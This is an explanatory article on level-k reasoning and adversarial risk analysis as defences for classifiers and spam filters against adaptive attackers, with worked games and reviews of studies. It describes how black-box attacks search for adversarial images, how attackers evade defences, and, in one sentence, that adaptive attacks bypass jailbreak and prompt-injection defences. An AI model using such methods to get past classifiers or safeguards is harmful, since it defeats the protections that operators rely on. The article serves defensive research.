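# Level-k reasoning as a defence against adaptive attackers

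## The game between attacker and defender, and the levels of reasoning

Level-k reasoning is a model of how a player in a game thinks about an opponent. A level-0 player acts without considering the opponent. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is at level 0 and picks the best response. A level-2 player assumes that the opponent is at level 1, and so on. Economists developed the model in the 1990s to explain how people behave in games they have not played before. Computer scientists have since used it to defend machine-learning systems, where a defender can simulate the attacker's next move and prepare a reply. *R2-B2* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents the main system that applies the idea.

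The target is usually a classifier, a program that assigns a label to an input such as a photograph. The attacker takes an input that the classifier labels correctly and alters it slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines the result, called an adversarial example, as an input that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong label in an untargeted one.

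How the attacker finds the alteration depends on their access to the model. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small change raises the classifier's error fastest, make that change and repeat, perhaps a thousand times. An attacker who can only send inputs and read the outputs must use a black-box attack. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) studies black-box attacks in which the attacker sees only the final label. The attacker starts from an image that the classifier already gives a label that would be wrong for the original, such as a genuine picture of something else. They then move it towards the original a little at a time, checking with each query that the label is still wrong. If the search goes well, it produces an image very near the original that the classifier still mislabels.

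The defender in R2-B2 leaves the classifier unchanged and transforms each incoming image before it reaches the classifier, to try to undo the perturbation. Each side chooses without seeing the other's current choice, and one side's gain is the other's loss. That last assumption is a simplification, because a defence can also cause the classifier to make errors on honest users' inputs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that a defender has to balance robustness against accuracy on ordinary inputs.

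### A game with two moves on each side

Suppose the attacker has two perturbations, a1 and a2, and the defender two transformations, d1 and d2. The table gives the chance that the attack succeeds.

| | Defender plays d1 | Defender plays d2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker plays a1** | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Attacker plays a2** | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Transformation d1 nearly cancels a1 and does little against a2; with d2 it is the other way round.

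A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes the opponent will do. A pure strategy fixes one action in each situation, so anyone who knows the rule and its inputs can predict the action. In this game, the opponent can exploit any pure strategy. If the defender always plays d1, the attacker's best response is a2, which succeeds 70% of the time. If the defender always plays d2, the attacker's best response is a1, which succeeds 80% of the time. The defender's best response is d1 to a constant a1 and d2 to a constant a2. Best responses therefore cycle from a1 to d1 to a2 to d2 and back to a1, so no pair of pure strategies is stable.

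The way out is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution from which the player draws the action, so that the opponent can predict only the odds. Let the attacker play a1 with probability p. The attack then succeeds with these probabilities:

- against d1: 0.1p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.6p
- against d2: 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

A defender who knows p will choose the option that gives the attacker the lower success rate, either 0.7 − 0.6p or 0.2 + 0.6p. The first falls as p rises and the second grows, so the attacker maximises the lower rate by making them equal. This gives p = 5/12 and a success rate of 45%.

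The same method works for the defender. If it plays d1 with probability q, then a1 succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.7q and a2 with probability 0.2 + 0.5q. These are equal at q = 1/2, where the success rate is again 45%.

The two mixtures form the game's equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. A defender who tosses a fair coin to choose between d1 and d2 concedes 45% whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker knows about the coin, as long as the outcome of each toss stays secret. The better of the two fixed defences, d1, concedes 70% to an attacker who knows the defender is using it.

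However, equilibrium play makes no use of an opponent's habits. If the attacker is a crude program that always plays a1, the coin-tossing defender still concedes 45%, whereas d1 would concede only 10%. A defender who predicts the attacker correctly concedes less than 45%, but one who predicts wrongly may concede much more. A level-k defence therefore relies on its predictions being right often enough.

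### Where the levels come from

The levels go back to a parlour game that Nagel (1995) studied in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Groups of 15 to 18 people sat in a classroom, and each person wrote down a number from 0 to 100. In some sessions, the person whose number was closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 German marks. The only equilibrium is for everyone to write 0, because if everyone wrote the same higher number, a player would gain by going lower.

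Level-k reasoning takes a different route and stops early:

- **Level 0** picks at random, which gives an average of 50.
- **Level 1** expects that average and writes 2/3 × 50 = 33.3.
- **Level 2** expects everyone else to write 33.3, and so writes 22.2.
- **Level 3** expects 22.2 and writes 14.8.

At level k the guess is 50 × (2/3)^k, so a player needs ten steps to get below 1. (Strictly, a player's own number also counts towards the average, which makes the exact best response a shade lower. Nagel saw no sign that anybody allowed for this.)

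In the first round, the 67 people who played the two-thirds version averaged 36.73, and none wrote 0. Almost half of the choices were near the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. The best choice was about 25, so two steps of reasoning came close to winning, while 0, the answer standard game theory gives, would have lost. The numbers fell over the next three rounds, but apparently not because people were thinking harder, since the most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps.

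One number per person is weak evidence of how that person reasoned. In *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, Stahl and Wilson (1994) gave each of 40 people a series of games in which each player had three possible moves, and withheld the results so that nobody could learn from earlier games. According to the survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), Stahl and Wilson could classify 35 of the 40 with at least 90% probability: 18 at level 2, 8 at level 1 and 9 as equilibrium players who made errors.

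The follow-up, *On Players' Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1995), used a similar design but got rather different results. It added new types, including a "worldly" type that responds to an estimated blend of other types. Stahl and Wilson classified seventeen people as worldly and only one as level 2. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type overfits the data. Either way, an estimated level evidently depends on which types the analyst includes, and a defender inferring an attacker's level from a short record of moves will have the same difficulty.

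An experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford, also in the survey, gave cleaner evidence. In it, 88 people played 16 two-person guessing games with a wide range of possible numbers. In at least seven of the games, 43 of them guessed almost exactly what a single type of player was predicted to guess. Of these 43 people, 20 matched level 1, 12 matched level 2, 3 matched level 3, and 8 matched the equilibrium.

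Real people rarely play at level 0, which exists mainly as the level-1 player's assumption about everyone else. In security, however, a level-0 attacker can be an actual program, and Dai and colleagues allow any existing attack method to fill the role. The finding that people stop after one to three steps gives no reason to expect the same limit in an attack algorithm, because its designer chooses its depth.

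### Responding to one level or to all the lower ones

A level-k player believes that everyone else is at exactly level k − 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, found this implausible and proposed that a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. In their model, the levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts that is fully determined by its average (here, the average level). Players at level k know the relative shares of the levels below them and assume that nobody else thinks as far as they do.

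If players reason 1.5 steps on average, a value the model's creators found to fit many games, a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. This player expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and so guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. Repeating the calculation for level 3 gives the last row of the table.

| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
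|---|---|---|
| 0 | random, averaging 50 | random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The two models agree at level 1 and differ at higher levels. A level-k player assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below, so a level-10 player thinks all the others are at level 9, and this belief becomes less accurate as the level rises. In the cognitive hierarchy model, beliefs approach the true mixture of levels as the player's level rises, and beyond some level further reasoning makes no difference. Camerer and colleagues count this convergence in their model's favour, but grant that the level-k rule fits the data about as well. According to Crawford and colleagues, no experiment had clearly separated the two models by people's decisions, although records of which payoffs people looked up favoured level-k.

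A defender who responds to a single level relies entirely on one guess about the attacker. Responding to a mixture of levels reduces that risk, but usually gains less when the single guess would have been right. R2-B2 is inspired by the cognitive hierarchy, but from level 2 upwards its players respond only to the level directly below, so it is strictly a level-k method. The average depth of reasoning in one population is also hard to apply to another. Estimates from guessing games ranged from about zero among students at a community college to 3.7 among game theorists.

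The guessing game is a poor guide to attack and defence in one respect, because more thought always moves the guess down towards the equilibrium. When one player wants to match and the other wants to avoid a match, the choices cycle as the level of reasoning rises. Crawford and colleagues take their example from M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions*, in which a fugitive, Ash, and his pursuers must each choose to go north or south. The south is warmer and a little better for everyone. In their version of the game, Ash goes south at level 1, north at levels 2 and 3, and south again at levels 4 and 5. The pursuers go south at levels 1 and 2, north at levels 3 and 4, and south at level 5. In the novel, an adviser sends Ash north because the pursuers will be sure that he will flee south, and the plan works. The adviser was reasoning at level 3 about pursuers at level 2. In equilibrium, by contrast,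 Ash goes south a quarter of the time and the pursuers go south three quarters of the time.

The game of perturbations and transformations is a contest of this second kind. Suppose the level-0 attacker chooses a1 or a2 with equal probability. Against that attacker, d1 lets 40% of attacks through and d2 lets 50% through, so the level-1 defender plays d1. If the attacker really is at level 0, the defender does better than the equilibrium rate of 45%. But a level-2 attacker expects d1, so it plays a2 and succeeds 70% of the time.

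### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Whether an attacker can foresee the defender's reply depends on what it knows. The word "adaptive" can confuse this point because it covers two kinds of attacker. A feedback-driven attacker uses the results of earlier queries to choose the next one, and need not know that a defence exists. The black-box search that moves gradually towards the original image works this way. A defence-aware attacker knows how the defence works and plans against it.

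Researchers who test defences usually use "adaptive" to mean defence-aware. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker gets to know the new version as well. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call such attacks "adapted" and use "self-adaptive" for attacks that retune themselves according to how the target responds. They treat an attack as a procedure with adjustable settings. One common black-box attack has settings for search radius, number of steps and size of jump, all of which can be tuned using feedback. Knowing that a defence looks for suspiciously similar queries gives the attacker a reason to add new settings, such as how far to rotate or shift the image between queries. A learning algorithm can tune the settings,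 but at the time of their paper a person still had to invent them. An attacker can both add settings and tune them, and they argue that a proper test should do the same.

The small game shows why a defence that holds up against a feedback-driven attacker may still fail against a defence-aware one. If the defender always plays d1, an attack program that can produce only variants of a1 will succeed about 10% of the time, even after learning from thousands of queries. Somebody who reads a description of the defence can write a program for a2 and succeed 70% of the time. The original program could not have revealed that figure, however many more queries it made. A level-k defence has a further weakness because it relies on predicting what the attacker will do. An attacker who knows the rule and has its inputs can run the same simulation, find the defender's reply and prepare for it.

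Even tests designed for defence-aware attacks can fail to reveal a defence's weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences evaluated against adaptive attacks by their own developers rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences. Defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks (prompts that lead a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read).

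In principle, a defence that holds against the best defence-aware attacker also holds against a feedback-driven one, because an attacker with full knowledge can also run a black-box search. But a test includes only the attacks that somebody thought of, which may not include the best one. Tramèr and colleagues found cases where black-box methods made progress and following the gradient, the usual method for an attacker with full access, was the wrong choice.

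## Predicting an attacker whose algorithm is known: fixed and randomised strategies

A level-1 defence starts with a copy of the attack, which for Dai and colleagues can be anything from random guessing to a published attack program. The defender runs the copy one step ahead to predict the next query, or at least the probability of each possible next query. The precision of that prediction depends on what the defender knows about the attack beyond which algorithm it uses.

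### What the simulation needs

To reproduce the next step of a feedback-driven attack, the defender needs the attack program's code and settings, the queries it has already made, and the exact feedback it received for each. If the program makes random choices, the defender also needs the random seed, the number that determines those choices.

A company that offers a classifier as an online service already has the queries it received and the feedback it sent. It may still struggle to tell which queries belong together if the attacker spreads them over many accounts. The attacker's code is easy to get if it comes from a public tool. The seed is the hardest to get, because the attacker can pick any number, keep it secret and easily change it.

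A defender that knows the attacker's algorithm, its inputs and its random seed can predict exactly what it will do. Without the seed, the defender can predict only the probabilities of the algorithm's random choices. Whether an attack counts as a pure or a mixed strategy therefore depends on what the defender knows as well as on the algorithm.

### Attacks with a predictable next query

One of the attacks that Dai and colleagues defend against is known as Parsimonious. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, designed it for attackers who can read the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The attack changes every pixel value by the largest amount allowed, so it only has to decide which values go up and which go down. Moon and colleagues had noticed that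 a standard attack with full access to the model also ends up pushing most pixels to the limit. Trying every combination is impossible, so the program searches greedily:

1. It divides the image into square blocks, separately for each colour channel, and starts with all of them lowered. For photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, this gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks.
2. It takes a batch of 64 blocks, raises each one on its own, and queries the classifier to see how much the loss grows.
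3. It keeps the most useful block raised, rechecks the next most promising one, and carries on until no block helps. It then lowers again any raised block that has become a hindrance.
4. After the last batch, it splits each block into four and repeats the process on the finer grid. It stops when the classifier gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

A defender who knows the order of the blocks can list the first 64 test queries before the attack begins. After that, the attack chooses queries by comparing losses, so the defender needs the numbers it actually returned, including any effect of its own transformations. Sorting the blocks into batches can be one source of randomness, which a fixed seed removes. The defender has little else to guess, because the initial block size is the only setting that Moon and colleagues leave to be tuned. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, the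 attack succeeded on 98.5% of images with a median of 237 queries, so a defender would typically have a few hundred queries to predict per image.

The other pure case is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best input to a function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. The attacker fits a surrogate model, here a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the payoff of each untried perturbation and gives a measure of uncertainty for each prediction. The GP-UCB algorithm then picks the perturbation with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty.

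Suppose the surrogate predicts a payoff of 0.50 for one perturbation, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 0.40 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.15. If the bonus is twice the uncertainty, the upper bounds are 0.60 and 0.70, so the attacker tries the second perturbation. Anyone with the same data and settings will get the same answer. *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2019) points out that this makes GP-UCB deterministic given the history of play, so it can fail badly against an opponent that adapts.

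### Why a predictable player keeps losing

The usual measure of that failure is regret, the payoff a player has lost compared with always playing the action that was best in hindsight. A player has "no regret" if the average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does. If total regret instead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the average loss per round never shrinks to zero.

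The small game, in which a1 succeeds 10% of the time against d1 and 80% against d2, and a2 70% and 20%, shows how this happens. Let a deterministic attacker play a1 in a fraction f of the rounds, in any order. A defender who can simulate the attacker answers every a1 with d1 and every a2 with d2, so the average success rates are:

- what the attacker gets: 0.1f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.2 − 0.1f
- what a1 in every round would have got: 0.1f + 0.8(1 − f) = 0.8 − 0.7f
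- what a2 in every round would have got: 0.7f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.2 + 0.5f

The regret per round is the larger of 0.6 − 0.6f and 0.6f, which is smallest, at 0.3, when f is one half. After 1,000 rounds, any deterministic attacker therefore has at least 300 fewer successes than the better of the two fixed attacks would have had against the same replies.

According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, an adversary can force a regret of at least T/2 over T rounds on any deterministic algorithm. With two actions, the adversary predicts the player's choice in each round and assigns it a loss of 1 and the other action a loss of 0. The player loses T in total. The two actions' losses also sum to T, so a player who always chose the better one would have lost at most T/2. The slides *Adversarial bandits* warn that an adversary can "exploit our exploitation", because a player who settles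 on what has worked so far is easy to anticipate.

Randomising defeats the adversary's method, because the adversary can no longer match its reply to each choice. In the small game, an attacker who tosses a fair coin between a1 and a2 succeeds at least 40% of the time, even if the defender knows about the coin. But the attacker's regret can still grow linearly. If the defender plays d1 in every round, always choosing a2 would succeed 70% of the time, while tossing the coin succeeds 40% of the time, so regret again grows by 0.3 per round.

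Random search, the simplest randomised attack, is weak because it draws each perturbation from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier results. The defender cannot predict any single draw but knows the probability of each, and these probabilities never shift towards perturbations that work better. To have no regret, a player must both keep each draw unpredictable and learn from the results.

### Randomised attacks that learn

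*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) introduced EXP3, which does both with very little information. The problem's name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, who sees only the payout of the machine just played. An adversary may have set the payouts.

EXP3 keeps a weight for each action and usually draws an action in proportion to the weights. A small share of the time, it draws from all actions equally, so that a few poor results never rule an action out. It then divides the reward it received by the probability of the action it played, and raises that action's weight exponentially with the result. The division corrects for how rarely it sees the rewards of unlikely actions. For example, an action with a reward of 0.5 and a 10% chance of selection gets an estimate of 5 when it is played and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true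 0.5.

Auer and colleagues proved that, with K actions and T rounds, the expected regret is at most 2.63 × √(T × K × ln K) if the player tunes the algorithm for T. They also applied their method to unknown games, where it approaches the payoff that equilibrium play would guarantee, which is a 45% success rate in the small game. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 310 successes, or 3 percentage points per round. An attacker using EXP3 would therefore average at least about 42% without having seen the payoff table, whatever the defender did between draws.

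GP-MW, from Sessa and colleagues, learns faster but has to see more. After each round, the player must observe the opponent's action as well as its own reward. It uses a Gaussian process to estimate what *every* one of its actions would have earned against that move, and then updates all the weights at once. In the attacker's case, if the defender has just played d, the update is:

- estimated payoff: r(a) = the upper confidence bound for playing a against d, or 1 if the bound is higher than 1
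- new weight of a: old weight × exp(−η × (1 − r(a))), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

The number η sets the speed of learning, and Sessa and colleagues choose √(8 ln K / T), which is about 0.17 for two actions and 200 rounds. Suppose the attacker starts with equal probability on a1 and a2, the defender plays d1, and the estimates are 0.2 for a1 and 0.9 for a2. The new probabilities are 47% for a1 and 53% for a2. The attacker shifts towards a2 even if it has just played a1. EXP3 could not make this shift directly because it gets no estimate for the action it did not play.

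For a fixed level of confidence, the regret of GP-MW is at most of the order of

√(T log K) + γ × √T

The first term accounts for the regret from facing an opponent who may adapt, and the second for the regret from not knowing the payoffs. γ measures how much T observations could reveal about the payoff function, and it grows slowly if the function is smooth and has few inputs. In that case, total regret grows more slowly than T, so average regret tends to zero. This guarantee is the first theorem in Dai and colleagues' R2-B2. It applies to a player who stays at level 0 and uses GP-MW against any opponent, including one that reasons at a higher level.

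The proof allows the opponent to react to everything the player has done so far, but not to the action the player draws in the current round. The theorem therefore does not cover a defender who sees that action before replying.

In tests on ten random games with 30 actions per player, GP-MW ended 200 rounds with less regret than a variant of EXP3. Sessa and colleagues also ran it on a film-recommendation problem in which an adaptive adversary chose the user. GP-MW's average regret shrank towards zero, but GP-UCB's did not. GP-UCB failed in the same way when the users were random and nobody was exploiting its predictability, so its failure against the adversary may not be due to deterministic play. In that experiment, GP-UCB chose each film for whichever user looked most favourable, which may explain much of the result.

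GP-MW and EXP3 are both hard to use for attacks on images. A black-box attacker normally sees the classifier's output but not the transformation that the defender applied, which GP-MW needs to know. Both algorithms also need a weight for every possible action, and even the coarsest grid that Parsimonious uses, with 192 blocks that can each go up or down, gives 2^192 perturbations. GP-MW's regret bound also weakens as the number of dimensions grows, because for a common choice of Gaussian process γ grows like (log T)^(d+1), where d is the number of dimensions of both players' actions together. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that GP-MW and EXP3 break down in high dimensions, so random search is the easy choice of randomised level-0 strategy for images.

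Thompson sampling is a randomised version of Bayesian optimisation that copes with such searches. It draws one plausible payoff function from the surrogate and picks the best perturbation under that draw, rather than adding a bonus for uncertainty. In the earlier example, where the predictions were 0.50 and 0.40, GP-UCB was certain to try the second perturbation, whereas Thompson sampling would try it about a quarter of the time if the two predictions are independent.

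A defender with the attacker's data can calculate the odds of each action Thompson sampling might choose, but cannot predict which one it will choose without the random seed. Thompson sampling can still perform badly against an adversary despite its randomness. Zimmert's thesis on multi-armed bandit problems gives examples of adversarial settings in which the algorithm's regret is almost linear.

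### What it is worth to see the move first

Before a randomised attack, a defender can know at most the probability of each possible move, not which one the attacker will choose. The small game shows how much this uncertainty helps the attacker. Each row of the table gives the attacker's success rate when the defender knows the attacker's strategy and makes the best possible reply.

| Attacker's strategy | Defender replies before seeing the move | Defender replies after seeing the move |
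|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | 10% | 10% |
| Always a2 | 20% | 20% |
| Fair coin | 40% | 15% |
| Equilibrium mixture (a1 with probability 5/12) | 45% | 16% |

A defender who knows only the odds of the attacker's coin toss does best with d1. A defender who sees the result can answer a1 with d1 and a2 with d2, which lets through an average of 15% (10% in one case and 20% in the other), 25 percentage points less than knowing only the odds. A leaked seed would give the same advantage, since it reveals the toss in advance. Seeing the move doesn't help against an attacker who always plays a1, because the defender already knows what it will be.

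In the right-hand column, the attacker also loses its reason to randomise. Its best strategy is to play a2 every time, which succeeds 20% of the time, and any mixture does worse.

A defence that transforms incoming images can often act after the attacker has made its draw, as in the right-hand column. The two sides in R2-B2 formally move at the same time. But when Dai and colleagues tested their defender against Parsimonious, GP-UCB and Thompson sampling, it chose its transformation for the image it had received. The attacker had already made its draw by then, so the randomness in Thompson sampling gave the attacker little protection.

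Other defences have to commit first. A company that retrains its classifier to resist an expected attack commits when the new version goes live, and one that publishes a model's weights cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. For these defenders, a switch from a pure to a mixed attack changes the figure in the table from 10% to 40%. A competent attacker who suspects that somebody is simulating the attack can make that switch by keeping the seed secret.

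The image doesn't directly show the defender the attacker's move, because it combines the original with the perturbation, and the defender usually has no copy of the original. A simulation can help separate the two. In the test phase of Parsimonious, for example, each query differs from the starting pattern in a single block. Prediction also saves time, because a defender who knows the next query can work out the reply before the query arrives.

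Always giving the same reply to the same image also creates a longer-term problem for the defender. The transformation and the classifier together form a new fixed classifier, and an attacker can use feedback to search it for weak points. In the small game, such an attacker would eventually settle on a2, and the defender would concede 20% instead of the 15% it conceded to the coin.

### When the model of the attack is wrong

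All of these figures assume that the defender has copied the right algorithm. Dai and colleagues tested the effect of copying the wrong one in synthetic games, which use artificial payoff functions. A level-1 player modelled its opponent as random search when the opponent was using GP-MW. The player did only marginally worse than with the correct model, though this test did not cover wrong guesses about the opponent's level.

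However, the player lost its guarantee. The second theorem of R2-B2 limits a level-1 player's regret only if the player simulates the level-0 strategy its opponent actually uses. The player did not meet this condition, so the drop was small in those particular games but is not guaranteed to be small in others.

It may have been small because GP-MW starts with equal weights on all actions, like random search, and moves away from them slowly. Early in a game, the wrong model therefore predicts the probability of each action almost correctly.

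The small game shows how the same mistake can become harmful. Suppose the defender believes the attacker chooses between a1 and a2 by tossing a fair coin, so it plays d1 every round and expects 40% of attacks to succeed. In fact, the attacker uses GP-MW, with η at 0.17 and accurate payoff estimates. Each round of d1 makes the attacker more likely to play a2. After 20 rounds, the attacker plays a2 with a probability of 88% and succeeds 63% of the time. A defender with the correct model would have switched to d2 after the fourth round, when the probability of a1 fell below 5/12.

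How soon a defender can discover such a mistake depends on the kind of model. If the defender has simulated a deterministic attack and the next query doesn't match, at least one of the code, settings, seed or history in the model is wrong. If the defender has assumed random search, no single query can contradict the model, and the defender needs enough of them to see that the odds have shifted. In the example, the attacker still plays a1 about 40% of the time when the defender ought to switch, and four queries are far too few to distinguish that from 50%.

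## Predicting an attacker whose goals and knowledge are uncertain

A defender who faces a person rather than a published attack program has no code to copy. The operator of a spam filter may know what spammers can do to a message, but not how much a delivered message is worth to them or how well they understand the filter. Adversarial risk analysis predicts such an attacker by assuming that it will choose whatever best serves its goals, given its beliefs. Since the defender doesn't know those goals and beliefs, it assigns probability distributions to them and works out the attacker's best attack under each possibility. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) explains how to apply the method to machine-learning systems.

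### From guesses about the attacker to a forecast

In the simplest case, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defender's choice. In *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, Wang and Neil (2021) describe a company that can protect an information asset at a cost of 100. An attack costs the attacker 100 and succeeds 80% of the time if the asset is unprotected, but 20% if it is protected. A successful attack is worth 200 to the attacker and costs the company 200.

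The company starts with the attacker's decision. Attacking an unprotected asset earns the attacker 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60 on average, so the attacker will attack. Attacking a protected one loses 60, so the attacker will stay away. The company therefore pays 100 if it protects the asset and loses an average of 0.8 × 200 = 160 if it doesn't.

This calculation treats the attacker's gain of 200 as known. Suppose the company thinks the gain could be anything from 0 to 400, all equally likely. The attacker would attack the protected asset only if success were worth more than 500, so it still stays away. It would attack the unprotected asset if success were worth more than 125, which has a probability of 69%. Leaving the asset unprotected now costs 110 on average, so protection is better by 10 rather than 60. The company's average estimate of the gain is still 200, but raising the price of protection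 by more than 10 would now reverse its decision.

The general procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a set of utilities U (how much the attacker values each outcome) and a set of beliefs P (how likely the attacker thinks each outcome is).
2. For each possible defence d, find the attacker's best action under that draw: A*(d) = the action a that maximises Σ U(a, θ) × P(θ | d, a), where the sum runs over the outcomes θ, such as success and failure.
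3. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which a comes out best is p(a | d), the defender's probability that the attacker will answer d with a.
4. Choose the defence that maximises the defender's own expected utility, Σ p(a | d) × V(d, a), where the sum runs over the attacks and V(d, a) is the average value to the defender of playing d against a.

The attacker's best action A*(d) is random in this procedure because U and P change from draw to draw. The resulting probabilities describe the defender's uncertainty about the real attacker, who has one set of goals and one set of beliefs and may be entirely deterministic.

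### What the attacker expects the defender to do

An attacker who cannot see the defence has to guess it, so the defender also needs a distribution over those guesses. In the small game, an attacker who assigns probability q to d1 expects a success rate of 0.8 − 0.7q from a1 and 0.2 + 0.5q from a2. If a2 also takes more work, and the attacker counts this as a loss of c, the attacker prefers a1 whenever q is below 0.5 + c/1.2.

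If the defender treats every q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and every c from 0 to 0.24, then a1 is the attacker's best choice in 60% of the draws. The defender's best reply is d1, and the defender expects 34% of attacks to succeed (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7).

An attacker who deliberately randomised, playing a1 60% of the time, would also succeed 34% of the time against d1. But the attacker in this example has one value of q and one of c, and makes the same choice in every round until something changes its mind. Its actual success rate against d1 is therefore either 10% or 70%. A defender who can observe the attacker's first move knows which rate applies and can prepare for the second move. If the attacker were deliberately randomising, its first move would not help the defender predict the next.

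The defender might do better by asking how the attacker would arrive at q than by treating all values of q as equally likely. Suppose the attacker expects the defender to make the best reply to some probability p of a1, but has no idea what p is and so treats all its values as equally likely. The best reply is d1 if p is above 5/12, so the attacker expects d1 with probability 7/12. With that belief, a1 is the better attack only if c is above 0.1, which has a probability of 58%. The extra step changes the forecast by two percentage points, and the defender still plays d1.

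The next step would be to ask how the attacker thinks the defender arrives at p, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues connect this chain with the level-k models of Stahl and Wilson. In their version, the chain stops when the defender lacks the information to model what one side thinks about the other, and the defender then uses a non-informative distribution, such as the uniform distribution over p. This distribution serves as a level-0 strategy, but it describes a lack of knowledge, whereas level 0 in R2-B2 is an attack algorithm.

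The chain of guesses starts only if part of the defence is hidden from the attacker. In Wang and Neil's example, the attacker sees the whole defence and has nothing to guess. An attacker that knows the training data but not the finished classifier still has to guess the classifier.

### Working back to the original message

A spam filter has to judge a message that somebody may have altered, without seeing the original. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) use a forecast of the attacker's behaviour to infer what the original message might have been.

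Suppose that spam and legitimate email are equally common and the filter checks for only two words, "free" and "meeting". Before any tampering, 10% of spam contains only "free", 0.1% contains both words, and none contains only "meeting", while 1% of legitimate messages contain both. If a message arrives with both words, a filter that ignores tampering puts the probability of spam at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 9%. Now suppose the defender's simulations show that a spammer with a "free" message would add "meeting" 60% of the time. Another 6% of spam would then contain both words, which raises the probability to about 86%.

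In general, if both kinds of error are equally costly, the filter calls a received message x′ spam when

p(spam) × Σ p(x → x′) × p(x | spam) > p(legitimate) × p(x′ | legitimate)

The sum runs over every original x that the spammer could have turned into x′, and p(x → x′) is the forecast probability of that change. The right-hand side has no such sum because Naveiro and colleagues assume that legitimate senders don't disguise their messages.

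To forecast the change, the defender needs to know how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to catch each version. Naveiro and colleagues follow the chain of beliefs for only one step, though it could go further. They represent what the spammer might think with a distribution around the filter's own probability that a message is spam.

One test of the method used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, with 54 relevant words. The simulated spammer could add one word to each message. The baseline, a standard filter called naive Bayes that treats words as independent of each other, classified 88.6% of messages correctly before the attack and 76.1% after it. The filter that modelled the spammer classified 91.9% of the attacked messages correctly. Further tests allowed two added words and used two more collections, with a faster version of the method that samples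 half of the possible original messages.

| Test | Accuracy of naive Bayes | Accuracy with attacker model | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed with attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, one word | 76.1% | 91.9% | 50.0% | 17.7% |
| Spambase, two words | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam, two words | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam, two words | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

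The Spambase filter did better on attacked messages than naive Bayes did on clean ones, mostly because its false-alarm rate was lower, at 1.9%. (The paper gives the naive Bayes rate as 68%, which is impossible with an accuracy of 88.6%; 6.8% would fit.) Naveiro and colleagues explain that a spammer in their model almost always adds a word, so a message that looks like untouched spam is probably legitimate. This suggests that a spammer who disguised nothing might get through more easily.

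### When the forecast is wrong

In these tests, the spammer's actual goals and costs were the averages of the distributions that the defender assumed. Naveiro and colleagues then made the defender's model less accurate by shifting the spammer's estimate of how likely the filter was to catch each message. They compared their filter with one that treated this estimate as known exactly.

When the spammer's estimate was close to what the defender assumed, the filter that assumed exact knowledge and the one that allowed for uncertainty did about equally well. In that case, a defender who assumed too much uncertainty did worse than one who assumed none. When the estimate was further from the defender's assumption, the filter that assumed exact knowledge lost accuracy, while the one that allowed for uncertainty stayed above 87% in every combination tested.

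This is good evidence that the method tolerates errors about one of the spammer's beliefs. But the defender was right about the spammer's goal, and the spammer could only add a word. A spammer who rewrote whole sentences could produce messages that the defender's list of possible originals doesn't cover.

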